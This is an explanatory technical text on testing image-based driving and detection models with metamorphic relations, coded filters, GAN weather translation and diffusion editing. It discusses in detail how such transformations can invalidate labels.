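The human-tolerated range that Hu and colleagues measured is another limit, but they measured it for one kind of change at a time. An image with a little frost and a little blur may be harder to read than the separate limits for frost and blur suggest, so a tester who combines changes would have to repeat the experiment with them together.

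### Pasting objects with MetaOD

Pasting an object into an image changes only the pixels it covers. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) uses pasting to test object detectors with a tool called MetaOD. Its metamorphic relation is that adding an object should not change what the detector finds elsewhere in the image. The tool works in five steps.

1. A segmentation network finds objects in a collection of photographs, and MetaOD cuts them out. From 1,000 images in COCO, a large public dataset of everyday scenes, it got 5,843 objects in 79 categories. It then discards the smallest 90%, many of which are blurred or incomplete.
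2. For a photograph that contains birds, MetaOD picks the stored bird whose pixels most resemble theirs and scales it to their average size. It does the same for each other category in the photograph.
3. It pastes the object close to an existing one, without overlapping anything the detector found. It makes ten such images for every detected object.
4. It runs the detector on the original and the new image, ignores the detection of the pasted object, and requires all the other detections to match. Boxes may drift a little, within an overlap threshold such as 0.5.
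5. If they don't match, MetaOD moves the pasted object towards the centre of the existing objects, backing up halfway when the failure disappears. This yields further failing images.

Step 3 places objects close together because of a trial in which a bird was pasted into 50 photographs. Pasting it next to an existing object caused failures in 17% of images, compared with 10% for random positions. Wang suggests that a nearby object disturbs the image regions that the detector uses to recognise its neighbour.

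The main experiment tested four commercial detectors, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and four public models. MetaOD made 292,206 images from 500 photographs, and 38,345 of them (13%) led to violations of the metamorphic relation. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across detectors. In one traffic scene, a detector stopped detecting a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD added another car. The failures that Wang checked by hand were all missed objects or detections of objects that weren't there, rather than wrong classes or badly placed boxes.

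The 13% does not estimate how often these detectors fail on ordinary pictures, because MetaOD chooses positions that are likely to cause failures, and about a quarter of the failures came from moving an object that had already caused one. Many failing images were also made from the same photographs, so a count of affected photographs would be more informative. Some failures may reflect only a small change in confidence. If a detector reports objects above a confidence of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a car disappear from its output.

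### How a pasted object can break the relation

The simplest way for a pasted object to invalidate a label is to cover the labeled object. Suppose MetaOD had pasted a van over 24 of the 40 pixels of a pedestrian's width. A detector that drew a tight box around the visible part would get an overlap of 16/40 = 0.4 with the old box and fail at a threshold of 0.5, although its answer would be reasonable. If the van hid the pedestrian completely, the old label would be wrong.

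MetaOD prevents this by forbidding overlap, but it relies on the boxes the detector produces. If the detector missed an object in the original photograph, that object has no box, and MetaOD may paste something over it. Step 4 also compares the new detections with the detector's original output, so MetaOD can report a corrected mistake as a failure. When the seed images are labelled, it is better to use the labelled boxes both for placing objects and for checking the new detections.

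A later paper by Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, loosens the overlap rule because a rectangular box fits a triangular object badly. Their method instead moves the pasted object towards the region that most influenced the detector's decision, and avoids covering the existing object "as much as possible". But that region may be smaller than the object, so pasting up to the region's edge could hide part of what the label describes.

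Errors in the cut-out can also cause false failures. If the segmentation network leaves part of a second object attached, such as half a bicycle behind a pedestrian, the detector may correctly report both objects. MetaOD ignores only one new detection, so it counts the other as a failure.

A pasted object can change the correct label of an existing object even if the two don't overlap. Many driving datasets have separate classes for pedestrians and riders. If the tool pastes a bicycle right beside a standing pedestrian, a person looking at the image may take her for a cyclist, and so may the detector.

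Other implausible placements leave the old labels correct but produce scenes that no camera will record. If a street contains one car 30 pixels tall and another 150 pixels tall, MetaOD makes the new car 90 pixels tall, which is three times too big if it is pasted next to the distant car. Wang checks naturalness by comparing the directions of edges in the original and new images, and finds agreement of 98% to 99%. Such high agreement is almost guaranteed when most of the picture is unchanged, so an image with a car floating in the sky could score just as well.

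### Traffic lights that change colour

Pasting objects leaves the existing labels unchanged. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests traffic light detectors, also makes changes that require a new label. The label gives each light a box and a state, such as "stop" or "go". The tool makes one kind of change per image, so changes don't build up.

TigAug has two families of metamorphic relations. The detector's output should be invariant under weather and camera effects, and equivariant under changes to the lights themselves. The twelve changes fall into three families:

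| Family | Change | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain, snow, fog, lens flare | stays the same |
| Camera | overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | stays the same |
| Traffic light | swap red and green | the state changes |
| | move a light sideways by its own width | the box moves |
| | add a copy of a light | a new box appears |
| | turn a light by 90 degrees | the box turns, and arrows may change meaning |
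| | shrink the scene, as if seen from further away | the boxes shrink |

To turn a red light green, the code cuts out the light, fills the gap, changes the cut-out's hue and turns it upside down. It then blends the light back into the image and changes its labelled state from "stop" to "go". Without the label change, the tester would count every correct "go" as a failure and pass a detector that still outputs "stop".

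When TigAug changes the color of a vertical traffic light, it also turns the light upside down, because red belongs at the top. If only the hue changed, green would appear in the red position, and a person might not know whether to trust the color or the position. TigAug also swaps all the red and green lights in the image together so that two lights for the same direction don't conflict.

Lu and colleagues trained four detectors on each of two public datasets, LISA and Bosch, and tested them on altered images. Mean average precision fell by 39.8% on average. For YOLOv5, a widely used detector, it fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on LISA. Turning the traffic lights by 90 degrees caused the largest drop, 63.9%. Motion blur caused a drop of 63.5%, and fog 50.3%. A detector's weakness on turned lights matters only if its operational design domain includes both horizontal and vertical lights.

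These figures include images on which the detector could not have succeeded. Three students who had not been told about the changes judged whether the altered LISA images looked natural, which took two person-months. They rejected 27.9% of the images on average. They rejected less than 10% for rain, exposure, motion blur and shrinking, but between 32% and 56% for the other changes. In many of the rejected snow and fog images, even people could not see the traffic lights, so reporting a missed light as a detector error would be a false alarm. Lens flare mostly looked wrong at night, and changes to the lights mostly failed where a labelled box was too large and the blending was visible.

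Lu and colleagues conclude that testers can use the images without cleaning them by hand, mainly because detectors retrained with and without the unnatural images scored about the same. That result supports using the uncleaned images for training. In testing, however, the original YOLOv5's score fell less once the team had removed the unnatural images, so part of the reported drop came from those images.

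The snow and fog results also show why a limit has to suit the object. A traffic light may cover only a few pixels, and fog can hide it while leaving every car in the picture visible. Since the code gives the exact new pixel values, a tester can calculate the contrast left inside each labelled box and reject images where it is too low.

### A comparison of 32 changes

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) found 38 kinds of image change in the literature and tested 32 of them, including noise, blur, weather, colour changes and black patches. They left out rotation, shearing and reflection because these can make the correct driving command unclear, two methods based on generative models because the results were often distorted, and zoom blur because it was too slow to run during a simulated drive.

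They set the limits by eye, strengthening each change until they could no longer understand the scene and then going back one step. They then defined five evenly spaced strengths below that maximum. This is quicker than an experiment with thousands of people, but it depends on the judgement of a few researchers who knew what the pictures showed.

The team tested SegFormer, a segmentation model, on computer-rendered street images, and DAVE-2, a driving model that controlled steering and speed, in two simulators. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five strengths. The first column of figures shows the average overlap between predicted and correct masks, and the other two show the share of drives completed.

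| Change | SegFormer, overlap | DAVE-2 in Udacity | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two parts of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
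| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

No single image change was the hardest for every system. Snow hardly affected the segmentation model. It stopped the driving model on most drives in one simulator but made little difference in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this gap partly to how the simulators model the car's movement. A tester therefore can't assume that the most effective filters for one model will also be the most effective for another.

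The two changes that hurt segmentation most affect the label differently. Random bright and dark pixels leave every object in place, so a low score points to a weakness in the model as long as people can still make out the scene. Blending lays one part of the image over another. Where road shows through a car, it isn't obvious which class the pixel should have, but the mask still gives only one, so some of the drop in score may come from false alarms.

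The team tested no geometric changes on the segmentation model because it judged that distorting the masks to match was not feasible. For simple shifts and rotations, however, the formula that moves the image can also move the mask. The team also criticised DeepTest's rotations, shifts and shears as unlike real driving, but kept shifts for the driving model, where shifts caused the most failures in Udacity.

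In a second experiment, they trained both models further on altered images and tested them on weather drawn by the rendering software. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and the share of foggy drives that DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57%. This suggests that crude filters expose some of the same weaknesses as more careful simulations of weather. But the extra training included new streets and roads, and both models also improved in clear weather, so the filters may not account for all of the improvement.

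## Translating weather and light with GANs

Coded filters are easy to check, but they render snow poorly because they apply the same formula to every pixel, whether it shows road or tree. A GAN trained on photographs of real snow can learn to treat the two differently, but the usual training methods don't prevent it from adding or removing the objects that the label describes.

DeepRoad uses a GAN to add snow and rain. Zhang and colleagues built it partly because they found DeepTest's fog and rain unrealistic. They argued that when a steering model fails on such an image, the tester can't tell whether the model or the image caused the failure.

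### Learning from unpaired photographs

The ideal training data would be pairs of photographs showing the same street at the same moment, one in sun and one in snow. Nobody can take such pairs, because the cars and pedestrians move before the snow arrives. Developers therefore use two unpaired sets, one of sunny photographs and one of snowy ones, taken in different places.

Unpaired sets show what snowy streets look like in general, but not which snowy picture belongs to a particular sunny one. Suppose the sunny set contains streets A and B and the snowy set contains streets C and D. A translator can produce the snowy set by turning A into C and B into D, or by turning A into D and B into C. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) point out in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* that infinitely many ways of matching the images are compatible with the same two sets, so a translator has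 to rely on some further assumption.

DeepRoad uses a method called UNIT, which assumes that a sunny picture and its snowy counterpart can share one latent vector. This vector describes the scene (a car in front, trees behind) without the weather. To translate a sunny picture, UNIT computes its latent vector and generates a snowy picture from it.

### The networks and losses of UNIT

UNIT has a separate encoder (E_sun or E_snow), generator (G_sun or G_snow) and discriminator (D_sun or D_snow) for each kind of weather. D_sun estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph of sunny weather, and D_snow does the same for snow.

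The tester adds snow to a sunny photograph x by computing G_snow(E_sun(x)). The two encoders share their last layers and the two generators share their first, which encourages the model to represent a scene the same way in both kinds of weather. Liu and colleagues concede that sharing layers alone does not guarantee a match, because the two generators could still turn one latent vector into unrelated pictures.

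Training adjusts the networks to improve three scores, or losses. The reconstruction loss applies when the weather stays the same. The encoder and generator for sunny images form a variational autoencoder, with the loss

$$L_{rec} = 100\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_{sun}(z) - x \rVert_1 + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E_{sun}(x)\rVert^2, \qquad z = E_{sun}(x) + \eta$$

The first term sums the differences between the pixels of x and the rebuilt image. The second keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. η is random noise. The weights 100 and 0.1 are UNIT's defaults, and the formula omits constants that do not affect training.

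The adversarial loss is what makes the translated images look snowy. With y standing for a real snowy photograph, it is

$$L_{adv} = 10\,\big(\mathbb{E}_y[\log D_{snow}(y)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D_{snow}(G_{snow}(z)))]\big)$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the other networks to lower it. If the discriminator gives real photographs a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the bracket is about −0.2. Once it can no longer tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, the bracket falls to about −1.4.

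The cycle-consistency loss compares the sunny photograph with the result of translating it to snow and back:

$$L_{cyc} = 100\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G_{sun}(E_{snow}(G_{snow}(E_{sun}(x)))) - x \rVert_1$$

UNIT also adds noise during this process and includes small terms for the latent vectors, as in the reconstruction loss. Each of the three losses has a counterpart for snowy photographs, and training uses the sum of all six.

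CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, published at about the same time, does without the shared latent space. One network G translates directly from sun to snow and another, F, from snow to sun. Its training combines an adversarial loss for each direction with

$$L_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1$$

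which counts ten times as much as each adversarial loss.

None of these formulas includes a label, and the terms that compare pixels are insensitive to small objects. In a 320 by 240 image, a distant pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels covers 0.3% of the area. If the pedestrian vanishes on the round trip and each of those pixels changes by 60 brightness levels out of 255, the image's average error rises by only 0.2 levels, less than a slightly wrong shade of sky would add.

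Liu and colleagues measured how much the constraints help on a task with known answers, turning satellite pictures into street maps. They counted a pixel as correct if its colour was within 16 levels of the real map's. The cycle loss alone gave 56.9% correct pixels, the shared layers alone 56.8%, and both together 60.0%. They had no correct answers for street scenes in different weather, so they showed examples.

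### DeepRoad's experiment

Zhang and colleagues took two Udacity recordings of sunny highway driving, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. They collected 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube, and removed the rain frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen. They then trained UNIT and used it to translate the sunny frames into snowy and rainy ones.

The choice of videos matters because UNIT learns what snow looks like from them. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues name one video for each kind of weather: a morning drive through snow in Greenville, North Carolina, and an hour of rain on a car roof. Liu and colleagues had trained their own weather translators on 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy frames from several days and cities. DeepRoad therefore learned snow from one road on one morning, along with whatever else was present or absent on that road.

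The team tested three steering models from the Udacity competition. Autumn estimates the movement between frames and passes it to an ordinary image-processing network. Chauffeur also has a memory that covers the previous 100 frames. Rwightman's internal details are not public. A frame counted as a failure if the new weather changed the predicted steering angle by more than a set bound. The table gives the number of failures at four bounds.

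| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

These counts come without totals, but if the team tested every frame of both recordings, Autumn failed on 56% of the snowy frames and 25% of the rainy ones at a bound of 10 degrees.

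Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can measure a model's robustness, and they rank Rwightman first. But the test compares each prediction with the model's own prediction in sunshine, so a model that barely responds to the image scores well. A program that always kept the wheel straight would have no failures, and on a highway it would often be nearly right. Autumn and Chauffeur both placed above Rwightman in the Udacity competition, where accuracy counted.

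The preprint and the published version report the same counts, but the published version is more cautious. The preprint calls the generated scenes authentic. The published version adds a check for camera images unlike the training data, and warns that the GAN is not controllable and that trees or cars may go missing. Neither version measures how often objects went missing, and both support the images' quality with a page of examples for the reader to judge.

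For a steering model, the label usually stays correct if a tree or a car in the next lane is missing, because the label depends on the course of the road. But heavy snow can hide the lane markings and the edge of the asphalt. If a generated image shows a smooth white plain, a person couldn't tell where to steer either, so a changed prediction would be a false alarm.

### Autumn's 5,279 rain failures

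Autumn's rain row in the table looks odd because it has 5,279 failures at every bound, so every frame that moved its steering angle by more than 10 degrees also moved it by more than 40. For Chauffeur, 90% of the rain failures lie between 10 and 40 degrees. Autumn's snow results are similar to its rain results, with only 12% of failures in that range.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn fails so often because it uses no information from earlier frames, whereas Chauffeur has its memory. This may explain part of the difference between the two models, but it fits poorly with their own description of Autumn. The model's input is optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame, so Autumn depends directly on that frame.

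That suggests another explanation, though it is only a hypothesis. UNIT translates each frame separately and, as published, adds fresh random noise to each latent vector, so a wet patch or a blurred edge can look different from one frame to the next. If a lane marking moves 4 pixels to the right between two frames, but the translator draws it 2 pixels too far left in the first and 2 pixels too far right in the second, the measured movement doubles to 8 pixels. A 2-pixel error would hardly affect a model that takes single images, but it could completely change Autumn's input. Rambo's thousands of fog failures in DeepTest may have the same cause, because Rambo works from differences between frames.

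Neither explanation accounts for the empty range between 10 and 40 degrees. A disturbed flow may push Autumn's output to one extreme value, or there may have been a fault in the experiment. A fault affecting nearly all of the shorter recording, and nothing else, would explain why 5,279 is close to that recording's 5,614 frames, but the published counts do not separate the two recordings.

A tester who sees such a row can run a quick control by passing the sunny frames through E_sun and G_sun. The output is still sunny, with the translator's flicker but no rain. If Autumn's angle jumps on these frames too, the weather is not the cause. A histogram of the deviations would also help, since it would make a gap in the middle easy to see. If flicker is the cause, each frame might still be label-preserving, but no camera would record such a sequence. Real rain also disturbs optical flow, so only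 footage of real rain could show how Autumn performs in it.

### How a translator can satisfy the losses and swap the labels

DeepRoad treats missing objects as a defect of image quality. The problem is deeper, because a translator can fully meet its training objective and still produce images that don't match the original labels.

The adversarial loss measures only how well the translated images, as a set, match the target set. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could match the target set even if it paired inputs with outputs at random. They added the cycle loss to rule out most of these random pairings by penalizing translations from which the original image can't be reconstructed.

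Some translators produce the wrong scene even though translating the result back recovers the original photograph. For example, if half the sunny photographs and half the snowy ones show a pedestrian at a crossing, a translator could turn sunny scenes with a pedestrian into snowy scenes without one, and vice versa, and the reverse translation could still restore the originals.

| Sunny seed | Translated to snow | Translated back to sun |
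|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | empty crossing | pedestrian |
| empty crossing | pedestrian | empty crossing |

Half the translated images show a pedestrian, as in the real snowy set, so the discriminator cannot distinguish the two sets. Each image also returns to its original, making the cycle loss zero, provided the image of the empty crossing somehow encodes what the pedestrian looked like. Yet every label is wrong, so a perfect detector would fail this test on every image.

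UNIT's shared latent space doesn't prevent translation from swapping scenes with pedestrians for scenes without them. One number in the latent vector could stand for "pedestrian" in the sunny networks and "no pedestrian" in the snowy ones. The reconstruction loss would still be low, because the encoder and decoder for each set of images use that number the same way. Liu and colleagues note that the same part of the latent vector may have different meanings in the two sets.

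A complete swap is unlikely in practice. Repainting a pedestrian in winter light is a smaller change than removing her, and networks like CycleGAN's are better at changing colours and textures than shapes. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the network barely altered the dogs. But they did see partial swaps. When the network coloured street photographs by class, it sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings. When it turned Monet's paintings into photographs, it often made daytime scenes into sunsets, perhaps, they say, because both losses accept either time of day.

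To restrain such changes of colour, they added an identity loss. It gives the sun-to-snow network a picture that is already snowy and penalises any change:

$$L_{id} = \mathbb{E}_y\lVert G(y) - y\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_x\lVert F(x) - x\rVert_1$$

This discourages needless repainting. It should also make a swap harder to learn, though not impossible, because the network would have to remove pedestrians from sunny streets but keep those on snowy streets.

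The same team measured how much content survives when a network generates street photographs from label masks. They ran a segmentation model on the generated photographs and compared its output with the original masks. The labels matched for 52% of pixels with CycleGAN and 71% with pix2pix, a similar translator trained on matched pairs. The segmentation model's own mistakes lower both figures, but they can't easily explain the gap between them.

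### When one set has more pedestrians than the other

A translator could make the swap. If the two image sets differ in content, a translator that matches them perfectly has to change labels.

Suppose 30% of the sunny images contain a pedestrian and 10% of the snowy ones do, since fewer people walk in the snow. Let a be the share of all images that lose their pedestrian in translation and b the share that gain one. For the translated set to match the snowy set,

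$$0.30 - a + b = 0.10, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = 0.20 + b \ge 0.20$$

At least 20% of the images must change, and in general the minimum is the difference between the two shares. Out of 1,000 sunny images, 300 have a pedestrian, and at least 200 of those lose the pedestrian. If a tester uses only images with pedestrians as seeds, at least two thirds of the generated images carry a wrong label.

Real translators do not match the sets perfectly. CycleGAN's discriminator classifies patches of 70 by 70 pixels, so it cannot directly measure the number of pedestrians across a street. The adversarial loss therefore pushes the translator towards the 20% figure, but the translator may stop well short of it. The push is still in the wrong direction, and testers can weaken it before training by choosing sunny and snowy photographs with similar shares of pedestrians, cars and trees. DeepRoad's sets,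 a sunny highway and one snowy drive, may have differed in all of these.

In *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020) found this effect when they translated images from the computer game Grand Theft Auto 5 into the style of Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets. Because the game images contain more sky and the photographs contain more trees, several translation models added trees to the sky.

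A tester who picks the generator with the best Fréchet inception distance (FID) may be picking the one that changes the most labels. FID, a common score for generated images, measures how closely the statistics of a generated set match those of a real one. In the pedestrian example, a translator that removed 200 pedestrians would match the snowy set better than one that kept them all.

### Content hidden in a faint signal

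The cycle loss doesn't reliably prevent a translator from deleting a pedestrian. A second network couldn't restore the pedestrian from a truly empty street, but the first network can hide the information needed to do so in the translated image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) discovered this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, when they trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the second network put the dots back in the right places when it turned the map into a photograph again.

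The map contained the information as variations in brightness too small for the eye to see. Chu and colleagues made them visible by amplifying the contrast. They also added faint noise to the map, with a standard deviation of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which changed the restored photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the restoration.

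A low cycle loss is therefore no evidence that a pedestrian is still visible in the snowy image. That image may show an empty crossing but encode her in a faint signal that only the second network can decode. The JPEG result suggests compressing the snowy image before translating it back, to check whether she reappears. If she doesn't, the faint signal probably encoded her. It is encouraging if she does, but a person still has to look at the snowy image itself.

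The faint signal could also directly cause the tested model to fail. Chu and colleagues compare it to an adversarial example, an image with small changes designed to make a network fail. They showed this only for CycleGAN's own second network, but a steering model or detector might also react to the signal, and the tester would attribute the failure to snow. Running the model on compressed copies of both the seed and the generated image would show whether the failure depends on the signal.

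### Tumours added and removed

The clearest experiment on how distribution matching affects labels comes from medicine. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained 11 CycleGANs to translate brain scans from one type of MRI image (Flair) to another (T1). They kept the share of Flair training scans with a tumour at 50% and varied the share of T1 training scans with a tumour from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, training one network for each share. They then used a classifier to detect tumours in translations of 300 scans that the networks had not seen.

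The classifier detected more tumours in the translated scans as the share of T1 training scans with tumours rose, which would not happen if translation preserved the label. A CycleGAN whose T1 training scans were all healthy removed tumours from sick patients' images, and one whose T1 training scans all had tumours added them to healthy patients' images.

The classifier was right only 80% of the time on real scans, so the exact shares are unreliable. But random errors would not rise with the share of tumours in the training data, and the added and removed tumours are clearly visible in the published examples. For comparison, the team trained two kinds of network on matched pairs. The first, a GAN, changed the diagnosis less than CycleGAN did, although its pixel errors still varied with the share of tumours. The second, which minimised pixel differences without an adversarial loss, was the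 most consistent and failed mainly when its training data contained no tumours.

*Cross-Domain Medical Image Translation by Shared Latent Gaussian Mixture Model* (2020) trained UNIT, which Cohen and colleagues did not, on CT scans with and without contrast dye. It reports that both UNIT and CycleGAN lost detailed structures. Tumours in scans differ from pedestrians on streets, and Cohen and colleagues made their most extreme training sets, with 0% or 100% tumours, deliberately unrealistic. Still, the mechanism is not specific to medicine, and a snowy highway video with no pedestrians is equivalent to the 0% case.

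### Adding constraints on the content

Later translators add a loss meant to keep the content in place. Jia and colleagues started from CUT, a method that trains the generator to make each patch of the translated image resemble the same patch of the original more than other patches. CUT compares the patches' features, which are numbers a network computes to describe their content. It still turned sky into trees, because the network learns these features without labels and they are not accurate enough.

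Their own method, SRUNIT, adds a requirement that small changes to the input leave the content of the output alone. In simplified form the extra loss is

$$L_{robust} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert S(x) - S(G(x + \tau))\rVert_2}{\lVert\tau\rVert_2}\right]$$

where S extracts the content features and τ is a small random disturbance (which SRUNIT applies inside the generator, at several layers). To turn part of the sky into trees, a translator has to treat some patches of sky differently from other, nearly identical ones. The new loss penalises this.

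To measure the effect, the team ran a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes on the translated images and compared its output with the original masks, using the average IoU over all classes.

| Method | Masks to photos: correct pixels | Masks to photos: overlap | Game to photos: correct pixels | Game to photos: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 66.4% | 0.213 | 66.3% | 0.238 |
| CUT | 75.1% | 0.234 | 64.6% | 0.204 |
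| SRUNIT | 80.7% | 0.272 | 67.2% | 0.227 |

SRUNIT's gain is large when generating photographs from masks, a task for which the team chose training images so that the two sets differed in content. Translating game images into photographs is closer to changing the weather. On that task, SRUNIT's pixel accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than CycleGAN's, and its overlap is lower. A third of the pixels still don't match the mask, partly because of segmentation errors. Most pixels belong to large classes such as road and sky, and SRUNIT's accuracy averaged over classes was only 33%, so the smaller classes did much worse. For day to night and summer to winter, the team had no correct translations to compare with and shows only examples.

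Theiss, Leverett and colleagues (2022), in *Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures*, sort the remedies by what they hold constant, and explain how each can fail:

- Some keep the pixels of the original and the translation closely related. Content can change without much change in this relation.
- Some look for a description of the scene that is independent of the weather, as UNIT and CUT do. This fails if content and weather can't be separated.
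- Some run a segmentation network on both images and require the same answer. This fails if the network can't label both kinds of image.

Their own method represents each image patch as a very long vector, with almost perpendicular vectors for different contents, such as sky and trees. Another network learns to undo the translation on these vectors, and the loss is the angle between the recovered vector and the original. If the translation turns sky into trees, the angle is large, and so is the loss. They report fewer invented objects than with earlier methods, including on game images translated to the style of Cityscapes.

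The segmentation constraint has a drawback that matters more for testing than for training. If the network that supplies the constraint resembles the model under test, the loss penalises the translator whenever that network segments a snowy image wrongly, even if the image itself is good. The translator then learns to avoid images on which such a model fails, which are the ones the tester is looking for. Using a different kind of network for the constraint reduces the problem but may not remove it, because different models often fail on the same images.

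A tester with labelled seeds has another option. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests adding a reconstruction loss only in the areas that people have annotated. For a pedestrian's box B, this could be

$$L_{box} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}|G(x)_j - x_j|$$

Erasing the distant pedestrian now adds 60 brightness levels to the loss instead of 0.2, because the sum covers only her box. But the loss also penalizes legitimate changes. She should be darker in a night scene, and a strong box loss would leave her in daylight. Comparing edges or features inside the box instead of raw pixels would allow more of the change. A loss computed only inside the box doesn't stop the translator from adding a second pedestrian outside it.

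Another approach is to train on crops of individual objects. *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models* (Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues) cuts cars and traffic signs out of BDD100K images and trains a GAN to change them between day and night. The crops included 54,563 cars by day and 19,178 by night. Every training image contains a car or a sign, so the discriminator would reject an empty street at any time of day, which removes the main reason for the generator to delete the object. The tester can also vary the time of day continuously to look for the point at which a sign becomes too dark to read.

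Mukherjee and colleagues call their images semantically valid but support this with examples, not a count. A discriminator that has learned what signs look like at night may accept a speed limit of 80 where the seed image had 30. They report that the network, though trained on crops, also works on whole street scenes, but these may contain objects that had no counterpart in training.

UNIT limits how many tests a seed can yield because it produces essentially one snowy version of each sunny image. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), it also depends on the two image sets having similar patterns. Its successor, MUNIT, splits the latent vector into a content code and a style code, so a tester can keep the content of one street and render it in several styles of snow. If the pedestrian is visible in four versions but missing from the fifth, the tester has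 reason to inspect the fifth by eye. But if the translator puts part of her into the style code, she may vanish from all five.

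## Editing images with diffusion models

DeepRoad could add snow only because Zhang and colleagues had collected snowy video and trained a GAN on it. A tester who also wanted dust storms would need dust-storm footage and another GAN. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion are already trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, so the tester can type "a road in a dust storm".

This avoids the small, mismatched training sets that led GANs to add or delete objects, but a milder form of the problem probably remains. A prompt makes the picture more like those that usually appear with similar captions. If photographs of dust storms rarely show pedestrians, the prompt may make an empty road more likely.

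Diffusion models are also slow, and successive edited frames may not match. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds to edit one 320-by-160-pixel frame, whereas a simulator produces several frames a second. Each edit starts from different random noise, so a tree beside the road can change shape or vanish from one frame to the next. In their review of 91 studies, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) list heavy computation as a common drawback, along with poor results on cases that are rare in the training data.

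Baresi and colleagues compared three ways to change the scenery in the Udacity simulator while keeping the shape of the road, which a lane-keeping model needs.

### Editing by instruction

The first strategy uses InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that takes a picture and an instruction such as "change season to autumn". At each step, the network estimates the noise to remove in three ways: with no guidance (ε₀), with the seed image (ε_I), and with both the seed and the instruction (ε_IT). It then combines them:

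$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 + s_I(\varepsilon_I - \varepsilon_0) + s_T(\varepsilon_{IT} - \varepsilon_I)$$

The tester sets the image guidance scale s_I and the text guidance scale s_T. Raising s_I keeps the result closer to the seed, and raising s_T applies the instruction more strongly. Baresi and colleagues set s_I to 2 and s_T to 10. A much higher s_T changed the shape of the road, and a much higher s_I made the edit barely visible.

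The seed guides the whole image, and the formula gives no extra protection to the road, kerbs, pedestrians, signs or other cars. The team's validator, which compares the outline of the road before and after the edit, rejected about 48% of the images, so the tester needs nearly two attempts for each accepted image. This is why editing by instruction had the longest test runs, even though it was the fastest strategy per image.

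### Repainting everything outside the road

The second strategy, inpainting, masks the road so that Stable Diffusion repaints only the rest of the image. The mask is exact because the simulator provides the pixels that belong to the road. The road's lane markings, edges and position stay the same, and the validator rejected less than 1% of the images.

For real photographs, the tester would need a mask drawn by hand or produced by a segmentation network. If the mask misses a strip along the kerb, the generator can repaint that strip. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the picture, in which one cell represents 8 by 8 pixels, so fine details inside the protected area may change slightly. Copying the original pixels back over that area prevents this.

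The mask protects only road pixels, so the generator can change everything else, including pedestrians on the pavement, signs and traffic lights. It can even change a car in the driving lane, because the car's pixels are classed as "car", not "road". This hardly matters for lane keeping on an empty track, but it would invalidate a detector's labels. The generator can also paint a side road or a strip of asphalt beside the protected road. A person might then drive differently, although no pixel of the original road has changed.

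The mask also preserves the lighting on the road, so the prompt "night" produces dark scenery around a road in daylight. Such an image tests whether unfamiliar scenery affects the model's output, but not whether the model can detect lane markings in the dark.

### Refining the repainted picture

The third strategy repaints the scenery in the same way and then reworks the whole picture, so that the old road and the new surroundings fit together. It adds some noise to the repainted picture and removes it again. If x₀ is the repainted picture and ε is random noise, the noisy version is

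$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

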